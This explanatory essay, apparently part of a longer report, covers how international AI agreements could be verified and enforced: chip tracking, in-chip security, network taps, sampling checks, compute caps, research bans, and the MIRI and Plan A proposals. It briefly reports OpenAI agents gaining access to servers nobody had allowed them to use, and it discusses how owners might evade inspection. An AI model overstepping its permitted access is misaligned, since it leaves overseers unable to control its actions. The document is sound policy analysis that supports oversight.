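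In January 2026 the bureau began reviewing exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case, rather than presuming it would refuse them. Applicants must certify, among other things, that the exports won't materially delay US orders, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). The institute says the decision immediately raised questions about whether the US could enforce the rules. Legal sales leave records that smuggling doesn't, so the change could make some chips easier to trace, but only if someone checks where they go after delivery.

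A US congressional committee has recommended that Congress pass the Chip Security Act, a bill intended to make exporters verify the location of advanced chips. In September 2026, the AI Futures Project still listed chip tracking among its recommended first steps. In the scenario, the search takes a year even with both governments cooperating. In the earlier worked example, AI progress is about three times as fast after a year. Governments would therefore need to start counting chips well before they had clear evidence of an intelligence explosion.

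## Checking what AI chips and researchers are doing

Inspectors who have found a data centre still have to work out what its chips are computing. From outside, a data centre used to answer customers' questions looks much like one used to train a forbidden model or to run AI agents that do research on their successors.

A system for checking compliance with an AI agreement has to satisfy both the inspectors and the country being inspected. Suppose the US and China have agreed to restrict AI training and automated research, and Chinese inspectors arrive at a data centre that the US has declared. They can't read everything on its computers, because that would give them the model's weights and customers' private data. They can't rely on the owner's records either, because the company and the US government might be hiding a violation together. The Americans, meanwhile, suspect that the inspectors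 have come to steal the model.

### What inspectors need to know

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspectors' job into four questions:

- Did the chips do the work that the owner declared?
- Did that work comply with the rules? An honest declaration can still describe a model that lacks a required safety test.
- Did the declared chips do any other large jobs?
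- Does the country have other large groups of chips that it hasn't declared?

Chip tracking addresses the last question. An agreement is only about as strong as its weakest answer to the four questions, because a government that wants to cheat will do it where inspection is weakest. Even good answers to all four wouldn't show that the rules make anyone safer, since a model could stay within a compute limit and still be dangerous.

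### Six layers of checking

To answer these questions, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checking for projects that use thousands of advanced chips over several months. Each layer is a set of similar methods and, if fully developed, could answer all four questions without the others, so a state that defeated one layer would still have to defeat the rest.

Security features inside the AI chips would give inspectors the most detail. Secure boot makes a chip run only approved system software, which could keep a signed record of the model, data and code behind each result. Confidential computing lets inspectors run an agreed test on a model without seeing its weights or showing its owner the test questions. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Chips could also be designed to stop working unless their licence is regularly renewed, which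 would make hidden chips much less useful. But whoever issued the licences could switch off a rival's AI industry, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

Today's chips aren't secure enough for this kind of monitoring. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke the protections of an Intel security component that had a high official certification. Engineers would need to develop openly tested security designs and find a way to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design. Chipmakers would then have to adopt the designs. Replacing just four million insecure H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

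Network taps are separate devices that copy some of the data passing between chips, so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. Technicians could add them to existing data centres, but taps that captured all the traffic would require manufacturers to redesign the equipment next to the chips. Researchers also need to write software that can check from the traffic whether a cluster ran only the job its owner declared. The software would run on small, jointly secured groups of computers, which nobody has built yet.

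Analogue sensors measure things like a chip's power use and temperature. If a meter recorded twice the electricity that the declared job should have used, inspectors would ask what used the rest. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that meters added to existing hardware can't show what happens inside a computation, so inspectors would also re-run random pieces of the declared work. This layer requires suitable sensors, tamper-proof enclosures, better estimates of how much power a given job should use, and tests for fabricated records. Precise measurement might require millions of sensors, one for every chip. Even then, small undeclared jobs could fall within the margin of error.

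Whistleblower programmes need much less preparation. Employees could confidentially read some of their employer's declarations and regularly meet inspectors in person, which would make it hard for the state to stop them from reporting false ones. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with work on Gemini, so a company like today's would have to keep many people quiet.

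Interviews might catch violations that no employee would report unprompted, because people who have agreed to lie may contradict one another. Inspectors would ask only about a narrow list of agreed subjects, to protect trade secrets. Reliable lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

National intelligence agencies provide the last layer of verification. They don't need the host country's cooperation, but other countries may be unable to verify an agency's claims.

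The six layers are not fully independent. A small, loyal and closely watched team could defeat whistleblower programmes, interviews and human spies together, and the taps and sensors would probably both depend on the same jointly secured computers. The risk that people will talk does strengthen the technical layers, because anyone who tampers with chips on a large scale needs accomplices. But automating research reduces the number of people who know what a company is doing. Builders and maintenance staff would remain, though they may not know what the models are working on. Baker and colleagues mention training AI systems that work as engineers to report violations, but this would offer little reassurance if the worry is that developers can't train AI systems to behave reliably.

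Estimates of how soon the hardware layers could be ready vary widely. *Verification for International AI Governance* concluded in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data centre computation but could do so after five years of serious effort. It estimated that external devices might take only several months to design and install, while new features inside chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's compute. Estimates from experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. A government facing runaway AI growth before this work is finished would have to rely mainly on people.

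### One request, from the customer to the verdict

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how inspectors could check individual jobs without either side trusting the other's chips. Cankaya published the draft to invite corrections, and nobody has built the whole system.

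Suppose a customer asks an AI model to make a computer program run faster. The request enters a group of up to a few hundred chips through a cable with a network tap on it. The tap can't distinguish this request from the rest of the traffic. It cuts the traffic into pieces and calculates a hash of each one, which is a short string of characters that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the data. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the request.

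Only hashes of the traffic leave the building. An optical splitter sends the same hashes to the owner and the inspectors, and the owner recalculates them to check that the network tap hasn't sent out anything else. The owner keeps the original traffic, or a way to reproduce it exactly, and a log of what each stretch contained.

Weeks later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random. The owner must supply the matching data to at least three separate sets of computers in a sealed room inside the data centre. The owner trusts one set, the inspectors trust another, and a third party trusts the last. Each set checks that the data match the hashes, runs the same model on the same request, and compares the answer with the recorded one. Software then checks whether the model is on an approved list and whether the task was permitted. The computers release a verdict only if all the sets agree. The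 request, the answer and the model's weights stay secret.

Re-running a job exactly is hard because AI chips round sums slightly differently depending on the order in which they add the numbers. The owner therefore has to record the type of chip, the software versions, how the chips divided the work and how many requests they processed together. Cankaya has shown that software can use these details to reproduce the original rounding for a small model, though not yet efficiently.

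A check can fail in three ways:

| What happens | What it means |
|---|---|
| The owner can't produce data that match the hash | The owner has failed the check outright |
| The second run gives a different answer | The records are false, the equipment has a fault, or the chips did something else |
| The sets of computers disagree with each other | The room releases no verdict, and both sides investigate |

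Inspectors wouldn't need to check many jobs. If a fraction p of the jobs break the rules and inspectors check n of them at random, the chance of catching at least one violation is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When 1% of jobs are violations, 300 checks give a 95% chance, and when 0.1% are, the same chance takes 3,000 checks. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the size of the data centre, which is one reason Cankaya hopes to keep the system's cost below 10% of the monitored hardware's, and ideally below 1%.

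This calculation assumes that a check always detects a violation in the work it examines. That's reasonable if the owner ran the wrong model, since the second run would give a different answer, but much less reasonable for automated research. The customer's slow program might manage a shop's stock, or it might be the training code for a more powerful AI. In both cases the approved model gave exactly the recorded answer, so a person or a program has to judge what the work was for. Cankaya considers using an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to detect. If the checking software detected only one in ten such jobs, inspectors would need 3,000 checks instead of 300 to catch a 1% violation rate.

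Proposals also disagree about where to put the sealed computers. *Verification for International AI Governance* favours a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. Cankaya prefers a room at each site, so that confidential data never leave it, even in encrypted form, but admits that each additional room is another place where secrets could leak. Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually make these rooms unnecessary. They prove mathematically that a computation took place as claimed and reveal nothing else about it, but they are currently slow. One system needed more than 13 minutes on one chip to prove a single pass of a modest language model through 2,048 tokens.

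### Why training is harder to check

Running a finished model, called inference, is relatively easy to monitor because the requests and answers are text and a small group of chips can run the whole model. A tap on the group's outside connection captures the important traffic.

During training, thousands of chips may work on the same model and constantly send each other corrections to its weights. These corrections are long lists of numbers that mean little by themselves, and they far outnumber the words in a customer's conversation. Inspectors could put their taps around the whole cluster, but would then see much less of what happened inside. Monitoring the internal connections would require much faster taps, which could probably examine only a random sample of the traffic.

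Inspectors can quickly repeat a model's answer, but repeating a whole training run might take months and many expensive chips. Baker and colleagues suggest repeating random segments instead. The owner would have to save copies of the model throughout training, and inspectors would start from one copy and check whether the declared data and code led to the next. However, invented records can still be consistent with one another, so researchers need further tests to rule out fabrication.

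Some training also looks a lot like inference. When a model learns by attempting programming problems, many of the chips are generating answers, just as they would for customers. A meter that could only tell training from inference might therefore misclassify one of the most useful training methods for automated AI research.

### False alarms

A second run might give a different answer because a cosmic ray flipped a bit in a chip's memory or the checking software has a bug. Such errors would be rare, but Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of jobs every day. With five million checks a day and one error per million, inspectors would see five unexplained mismatches a day, or more than 1,800 a year.

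Treating every mismatch as a violation would probably make the agreement collapse within weeks, but ignoring them all would let a cheating government blame real violations on faulty equipment. Cankaya compares the danger of overreacting to the overconfident American claims about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The pattern of mismatches would help inspectors tell faults from cheating, because random faults shouldn't keep occurring on the same kind of job. The parties could also test the system together before relying on it, to learn which errors to expect.

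They would still need to agree on how to handle the remaining mismatches. Baker and colleagues describe a series of responses, in order: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary pause of the suspect cluster, and partial penalties. This is sensible when AI is advancing at an ordinary pace. During an intelligence explosion, a government that wanted to delay could drag out the early steps for months, so each of those steps would need a short deadline.

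### Why a limit on training compute wears out

Even a perfectly verified cap on the FLOP in any training run would become less useful over time as algorithms improved.

In the earlier worked example, software efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months. After two years, or about 5.3 doublings, the same cap allows about 40 times as much effective training (2^5.3 ≈ 40). At Forethought's slower estimate of a threefold gain each year, it allows nine times as much.

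| Time since the cap took effect | Effective training under the cap, if efficiency doubles every 4.5 months | If efficiency triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 1 year | 6 times | 3 times |
| 2 years | 40 times | 9 times |
| 3 years | 256 times | 27 times |

If automated research made each doubling take less time than the last, as in the accelerating version of the example, the cap would allow about 1,000 times as much after only 18 months.

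Regulators could keep lowering the cap, but if the number of chips needed keeps halving every 4.5 months, a training run that needs 40,000 chips today would need about 1,000 in two years. Verification methods designed for many thousands of chips would no longer cover it. The number might fall more slowly, because some new algorithms work well only in very large training runs, which the cap would prohibit. Baker and colleagues still accept that verification probably can't hold AI below a fixed level of capability forever. They see it as a way to give society time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences. They suggest limiting chip production, and perhaps experiments with new algorithms that need a lot of compute, if that takes longer than expected.

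### Restricting research itself

A compute cap becomes less effective as algorithms improve, and limits on research would slow that improvement. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) argues that a lasting halt would have to cover algorithms and data as well as compute, and lists 28 measures that could help governments enforce one. The paper doesn't say exactly which research to ban. This is a large gap, because a ban on all new training would be far easier to check than a ban on "research that improves general AI capabilities", which would require judging almost every experiment.

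| Target | Number of measures | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Rewards for whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, short-notice inspections, sting operations | A small project leaves few traces |
| Declared AI organisations | 12 | AI review of code, resident auditors, approval of research plans, monitoring of work devices | Inspectors can't easily be sure they have seen all the code |
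| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code and data, monitoring of requests to models, lists of approved models | Undeclared chips escape the checks |
| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Better security, limits on releasing weights | Ideas are easy to leak |

The least intrusive measures resemble existing business law. Several employees from different departments could periodically sign a statement that their company is doing no banned research, much as American executives certify their companies' financial reports. This would cost little but wouldn't stop a determined government. Whistleblower rewards are more promising. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

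Other measures would seriously intrude on researchers' lives. Researchers might have to work in secure rooms without their phones, run monitoring software on their work computers, submit papers to a government body before publication, or take lie detector tests, whose reliability is unproven. Scher thinks it is reasonable to estimate that tens of thousands of people worldwide have the relevant skills. The paper warns that governments could use some of these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. An AI reviewer that read a company's code and reported only suspected violations would be less invasive than a human one, provided nobody could fool it. Monitoring AIs that do research would also raise fewer objections than monitoring people.

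Some of these restrictions conflict with Plan A's requirement that companies publish their research. Publication makes forbidden work easier to notice and prevents one company from keeping a dangerous lead, but it also helps covert projects. Scher prefers to keep sensitive algorithms and data secret, but recognises that algorithmic secrets are often small and easy for people to take to another organisation.

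A more basic problem with research bans is that many useful experiments are small. Scher cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that size. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a bigger cluster. If inspectors reviewed the code for training runs on every large declared cluster, a covert team couldn't easily use those chips to exploit its discoveries, though it could still use a large data centre of its own if it had hidden one.

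Scher considers secret data centres the hardest part of the problem, especially once AI can do research by itself. Until then, a covert project needs chips and rare human experts, who may reveal it, resign or turn down the job. After that, it needs little besides chips and a copy of a capable model. A ban on research would therefore be much easier to verify if it began before companies had fully automated their research.

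Even an imperfect ban would be useful. Scher guesses that making frontier AI research a crime would cut the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If a tenth of the effort produced a tenth of the progress, efficiency would double every 45 months instead of every 4.5. After two years, the same capped amount of compute would do only about 1.4 times as much, compared with 40 times without the ban. The guess is speculative, and it would be wrong if AI systems secretly did the research that people had stopped doing. But it suggests that compute limits and research limits would work much better together than either alone.

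### People still have to judge the evidence

Critics of Plan A argue that better monitoring can't make officials act on the findings. Someone must decide whether a discrepancy is an accounting error or a hidden project, and whether an ambiguous experiment breaks the rules. That person may be under pressure from a company, an ally or a president who doesn't want a violation found. In some of the failures the AI Futures Project imagines for its own plan, the monitoring works, but regulators defer to the companies and approve systems whose risks they have underestimated.

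Supporters can reply that the plan depends more on incentives than on anyone's character. If a country would lose more than it could gain from a violation, even a dishonest leader has a reason to comply. But the incentive works only if violators expect other governments to respond. If inspectors have a 95% chance of detecting a violation and their governments act on only one detection in five, a violator faces a 19% chance of punishment. The critics are right that political judgement could remove most of the benefit of good verification.

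Automatic penalties would remove that discretion, but they would also let a faulty sensor set off an international crisis. *Verification for International AI Governance* leaves states to choose whether to automate the checks fully, use human judgement for every check, or use it only when the signals are ambiguous. One possible compromise is to pause the suspect cluster briefly and automatically whenever its owner can't explain a serious mismatch by a fixed deadline. The owner would lose some money and computing time if the pause was a mistake, but it would be easy to reverse, so governments could agree to it on weaker evidence than they would want for sanctions or an attack.

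## International agreements to slow or halt AI development

Inspectors can check whether a country is keeping to an AI agreement, but governments first have to decide what to forbid. Two unusually detailed proposals would have the US and China lead, and would track and inspect chips in similar ways. One would halt frontier development until people know how to build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. The other would let development continue more slowly, with superintelligence arriving in 2040.

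### A halt led by the US and China

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, drafted a treaty to halt AI development. They believe companies are on course to build superintelligence before anyone has solved alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the aims people intend.

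The US and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would set policy, approve short-notice inspections and supervise a technical body that runs the agreement. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions. Other states would join the coalition, and powerful ones might later get a seat on the council. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together but did nothing about the rest of the world, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

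The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so in practice the draft limits how much computation can be used in training.

| Type of training | Amount of computation | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| New model | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only listed techniques |
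| New model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

Under these limits, no one could legally repeat the training run for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, because it took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Companies could keep using the models they already had.

Owners would also have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The purpose is to make illegal training too slow to be worthwhile on chips that nobody monitors. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second. If 16 of them run at half their maximum speed, the time for a training run of F operations is

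F ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.5) seconds

On the largest cluster allowed to go unmonitored, a training run would take about four years for 10^24 FLOP, five months for 10^23 and two weeks for 10^22. The size limit would therefore work well against the largest runs, but someone with an unmonitored cluster could still complete a medium-sized run that legally needed approval.

Better algorithms would weaken even the four-year barrier. If the compute needed for a given result fell threefold a year, then after three years the same chips could match the result of today's four-year training run in under two months. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that advances general AI or makes the agreement harder to verify, while exempting specific applications such as self-driving cars. They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. By one estimate they cite, the transformer design cut compute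 requirements 7.2-fold, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A future method might not need large numbers of chips at all.

Countries outside the agreement couldn't buy AI chips or the machines to make them. If one tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project in other ways. Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as political support grows, because they don't expect governments to accept all of this at once.

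Governments might lift the halt after alignment researchers had built a track record of solving problems over several years and experts agreed that their methods worked. Other possible conditions are strong controls on misuse and a single AI project under worldwide monitoring. Governments could easily disagree about whether these conditions had been met. Because the council decides by consensus, either the US or China could probably keep the restrictions in place after the other thought it was safe to lift them.

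Scher and colleagues believed the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025, but warned that this could change. Their draft focuses on training because they assumed that existing models are safe to use. They acknowledged that if a model could already automate much of AI research, governments would also have to control its use, which would require more invasive monitoring. AI was leading 26% of Anthropic's research and development by August 2026, so a treaty signed now might already need those controls.

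### A slower route to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project presents Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its scenario, the US and China delay superintelligence by ten years from 2030, when it would otherwise have arrived. During the delay, companies continue to develop AI in inspected data centres, and regulators decide which systems to approve.

Under Plan A, AI improves mainly because companies add chips, while regulators try to hold back better algorithms. More chips also mean more capacity to build something dangerous, but inspectors can count chips and have no comparable way to count algorithmic ideas. Governments can therefore see roughly how fast capability is rising and slow it down by limiting new chips.

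The drawback is that the world ends up with an enormous stock of chips. A participant in the AI Futures Project's online discussion points out that an unexpected algorithmic breakthrough would then have a much larger effect than if the world had restricted chips. If researchers found a method ten times as efficient, every data centre that adopted it could do ten times as much.

| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
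|---|---|---|
| Goal | No superintelligence until people can build it safely | Superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2030 |
| New frontier models | Banned | Allowed with approval |
| Chips | Large groups only in monitored facilities | A growing stock, mostly in inspected data centres |
| Research on better algorithms | Banned | Slowed, and open to the public |
| Smallest target of the chip search | A group of more than 16 H100-equivalents | A company with about 2,800 H100-equivalents |

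The two proposals treat small developers very differently, as the last row shows. A company just below Plan A's threshold of 2,800 H100-equivalents could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about eight days with its chips at half their peak speed. The MIRI draft would ban a run of that size as too dangerous. Plan A's threshold makes sense only if declared companies have already built much stronger models and society has adapted to them.

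### How long an agreement could last

Much of the disagreement is about whether a halt could last for decades. One participant in the discussion of Plan A says the AI Futures Project expects the treaty to break down eventually, after which countries would resume racing. On this view, governments should slow AI only enough for alignment research to get ahead of capabilities research, and should not count on unlimited time.

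If a halt did collapse, its members might be in a worse position than when they signed. The MIRI draft lets factories continue to make chips under monitoring. After ten years without large training runs, companies could have many times more chips but no experience with models between today's and the largest those chips could train. They might then make several years' worth of progress in their first few runs. If Plan A collapsed, companies would have more capable AI to race with, but regulators and safety researchers would have studied each stage of its development.

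This favours Plan A if the deal is likely to fail within about a decade, but it favours the halt if the deal could last much longer, because AI gets closer to superintelligence every year under Plan A. The AI Futures Project's scenario includes a variant called Plan S, which one participant describes as an attempt to gain more than 25 years. A member of the project writes that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

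Another participant suggests reversing Plan A's main control by letting algorithms keep improving while governments severely restrict the supply of chips. The participant thinks this could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years in many cases. Governments would need to police researchers much less, but the compute needed for a dangerous model would fall every year, so inspectors would have to search for smaller and smaller groups of chips.

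People also disagree about how to use a long delay. One participant, who thinks alignment may be far too hard for people as they are now, wants to use it to raise human intelligence. A member of the project replies that a large rise across the world's population would be almost impossible within 30 years, and that smarter people might build superintelligence faster. The point about timing is persuasive, but there is still a case for a long halt, since nobody knows how hard alignment is and ordinary researchers might also need several decades.

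The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has been in force since 1970 and has 191 members. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea left and built them too. Four failures is a fairly good record for nuclear weapons, but Scher and colleagues consider one superintelligence as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so the agreement they propose would have to do better.

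### Whether AI should help make AI safe

Companies hope to hand much of alignment research to AI systems. If that worked, a short pause might be enough, because a team of a million AI systems could perhaps do in a year what would take human researchers decades. Plan A allows for this, since companies continue to build stronger models that safety researchers can study and use. The MIRI draft mostly rules it out by stopping development before such models exist.

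Scher and colleagues object to relying on automated alignment research for two main reasons. Early systems may not be clever enough to solve alignment, and those that are may already be too dangerous to build. People would also have to trust the systems' work before they knew how to make the systems trustworthy. Researchers might get useful work out of a misaligned system by watching it closely, but Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could justifiably be confident of having done so.

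AI made the investigation of the Hugging Face attack much faster, but it also made errors that people missed for some time. The investigators could at least check its work against the transcripts, but nobody could safely check a proposed method for controlling a superintelligence by trying it on one.

Some parts of the work are easier to check. AI systems could look for security flaws, write tests or try to make another model misbehave, and people could confirm many of the results. Using AI for these tasks would be reasonable under either agreement, since existing models can do some of them. The main dispute is over whether to build more capable models to get better safety research. That risk seems hard to justify until people can reliably judge the research those models produce.

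### What covert projects gain from delay

A covert project could overtake declared companies more easily under a halt than under Plan A. If declared companies stop improving their models in 2027, a covert project that makes slow progress will eventually pass them, and it would have 20 years to do so if the treaty lasted that long. Under Plan A, the declared companies keep improving their models, so a covert project would have to progress faster than they do. If the AI Futures Project is right that a covert project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, Plan A's ten-year delay would end before that could happen, but a halt of several decades would not.

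Plan A makes companies publish their ideas, so a covert team can read them. The MIRI draft tries to prevent the research that produces such ideas, so a covert team would have to do its own with few chips and few people to consult. One critic of Plan A in the AI Futures Project's discussion goes further and would make it a serious crime to share advanced AI research without clearance, as the US did with sensitive military uses of radar.

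The same critic would station Chinese officials and researchers in American AI companies and Americans in Chinese ones. This would prevent either country from gaining a hidden lead. But another participant objects that if either side discovered an extremely efficient algorithm, both governments would know about it, and each could cheat by running superintelligent systems in secret.

A member of the project objects to the secrecy itself, because limits on what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge risks and check companies' claims that their systems are safe. This is a serious drawback, since under the critic's plan the people best placed to warn that the agreement was failing could go to prison for giving the technical details.

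Scher and colleagues recognise that leaders might eventually have to choose between the risk that a covert project succeeds and the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A leader could have to make that choice based on one uncertain intelligence report. An agreement meant to last longer has to stay in force through more such reports.

### Objections to slowing down

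Sanctions and chip embargoes could stop most countries from violating an agreement, but they would be much less effective against the US or China. The MIRI draft makes enforcement against those two countries harder by requiring the council to approve short-notice inspections by consensus. Read literally, that rule would let either country block an inspection of its own territory. The draft also supports each country's own intelligence gathering, so the other side would still have some information after a refusal. But the main penalty would be the collapse of the agreement, unless the other country was willing to threaten sabotage.

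Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would endanger the country that built it along with everyone else, so leaders who understood this would want the agreement to work. This is a good argument that a treaty is possible, but the danger would do little to deter a leader who thinks it is exaggerated. Such a leader could come to power in either country during a halt that lasts for decades.

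A halt could also delay advances that would save lives. Scher and colleagues accept that it would mean giving up useful capabilities, though people could still use existing models and specialised AI. As a rough comparison, about 60 million people die each year, or 600 million in ten years. If a ten-year halt reduced the chance of human extinction by five percentage points, it would save, on average, 400 million of the 8 billion people now alive. Faster AI development would have to prevent two thirds of all deaths in that decade to save as many. If the halt reduced the risk by only one point, preventing about one death in eight would be enough.

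The result therefore depends mainly on how much a halt would reduce the risk, which nobody can measure. Counting future generations makes the case for delay much stronger, while the possibility that superintelligence would greatly lengthen people's lives weakens it. Scher and colleagues base much of their argument on a 10% chance of extinction. In a 2023 survey they cite, only 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task.

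Some people would prefer to build better defences, as societies do with most dangerous technologies. Scher and colleagues agree that defences are worth having but think attackers would have the advantage in some fields, such as biological weapons. Even where defenders eventually win, a dangerous period may come first. For example, AI might learn to attack power grids and hospitals before anyone has used it to repair their software.

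An agreement could also protect the companies that are already ahead. Under the MIRI draft, a company that had trained a powerful model before the treaty could keep selling it, while a newcomer could not train any model above 10^24 FLOP. Plan A reduces this advantage by making companies publish their research, but regulators could still favour a company when deciding which systems to approve. Neither proposal treats countries equally. The US and China would have vetoes that Brazil or India would lack, although a failure would harm people everywhere.

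Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse powers to monitor chips and researchers. They want several countries to share control, with narrow legal limits and public reporting. They mainly reply that unrestricted development is more dangerous for freedom, because between one and ten people might end up in control of an aligned superintelligence. That is a strong argument for some external control, but it doesn't show that a two-country council could safely hold that control.

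### Limiting what AI can reach

A different objection is that governments are trying to limit the wrong thing. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that an AI system's intelligence matters less than what it knows and what it is able to do. Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu, represents a system's real-world competence as

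IKC + KC + C

Here I is intelligence, K is useful knowledge and C is control, meaning the actions the system can take. Each has a value from 0 to 1. The first term stands for new discoveries, the second for the use of existing methods, and the third for the direct effect of having power. A system with I = 1, K = 0.5 and C = 0.1 has a total of 0.2. Halving its intelligence lowers the total to 0.175, while halving its control lowers it to 0.1.

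This formula expresses Luuk's view clearly but isn't evidence for it. Control appears in all three terms, so halving it always halves the total. The more substantial argument is that testing ideas takes time. A brilliant scientist may choose better experiments than an ordinary one but still has to wait for the results.

Luuk models this with a number β, the chance that a researcher picks out the best available idea. Otherwise the researcher picks at random and succeeds with probability r, the share of ideas that would work. The chance of choosing a useful idea is

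π = β + (1 − β)r

If one idea in ten would work, a researcher with β = 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time and one with β = 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time, so the first is 4.8 times as fast. As useful ideas become rarer, the advantage approaches but never exceeds ninefold (0.9 ÷ 0.1).

In Luuk's simulations, even a researcher who always chose correctly took 902 units of time when each test was slow, as in a laboratory, compared with 9.4 when tests were 100 times faster, as in software. In the software case, requiring outside authorisation for some steps cut the advantage of a researcher with β = 0.9 over one with β = 0.1 from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold.

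These results support strict controls on AI access to laboratories, weapons and critical infrastructure. They are less useful against an intelligence explosion, because testing AI software takes much less time than most biology experiments. Luuk acknowledges that purely digital work weakens the protection. In the model, intelligence affects only which idea a researcher tests. A superintelligence might also design faster experiments or learn more from each one, in which case the ninefold limit would no longer apply.

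An AI system's control can also change, as it did in July when OpenAI's agents gained access to servers that nobody had allowed them to use. Luuk counts such a break-in as a gain in control, but the agents' ability to break in depends partly on the intelligence and knowledge they already have. A country that kept AI out of its own power stations would also gain little protection from a system that someone else had given more freedom. Limits on access would be a valuable addition to limits on development, and governments could introduce many access limits without a treaty, but they can't replace an agreement if the aim is to slow the feedback loop.

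### The US-China talks of 2026

In September Dario Amodei asked the AI industry to slow down. That month the US and Chinese governments, which would have to lead either of the proposed agreements, began a dialogue on AI with a much narrower aim. The first round took place during trade talks in the US, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the round.

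When President Trump and President Xi then met in Washington, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The White House calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, so the talks aren't necessarily limited to AI far beyond human ability. Berkowitz notes that it wasn't clear what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other. An escaped model running on servers in both countries would clearly count. It's much less clear whether a sudden doubling of research speed inside one company would, but a government trying to slow an intelligence explosion would need to know about it.

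In a speech on 10 November, Bessent added that he expected the US and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such exchanges could be useful even between rivals, since neither gains if the other's model escapes. They also resemble the first stage of the MIRI proposal, transparency and confidence-building. None of the announced measures limits how much AI either country trains or gives inspectors access to its data centres.

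Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), an official Chinese account, reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. It doesn't mention slowing development. On 20 November, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

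The military agreement limits what AI can control rather than how intelligent it can be, much as Luuk recommends. It was probably easier to reach because neither country has to give up a more capable model. But it would be very hard to verify, because an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer made a decision or just approved a computer's recommendation. Bessent also said the agreement would not affect competition between the two countries, in an interview covered by The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

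The White House had promised another round of the AI dialogue by November. In mid-November, the Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the US and Chinese governments had confirmed it for the 27th. The report was published before then, so it can't show whether the meeting took place or what it achieved.

American policy on slowing AI is unclear. Trump said he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. At the Shenzhen summit he also said the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. These statements are compatible if he supports only national rules, but both of the proposed agreements need international ones. Some American politicians want much more, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress who has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban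 on superintelligence.

China has its own reservations about a two-country arrangement. In September a foreign ministry spokesperson said China was willing to keep talking to the US but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, as Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports. A UN process would give other countries more say than the MIRI council would, but would probably take longer. Even with only two parties, the US and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START nuclear arms treaty in 1991.

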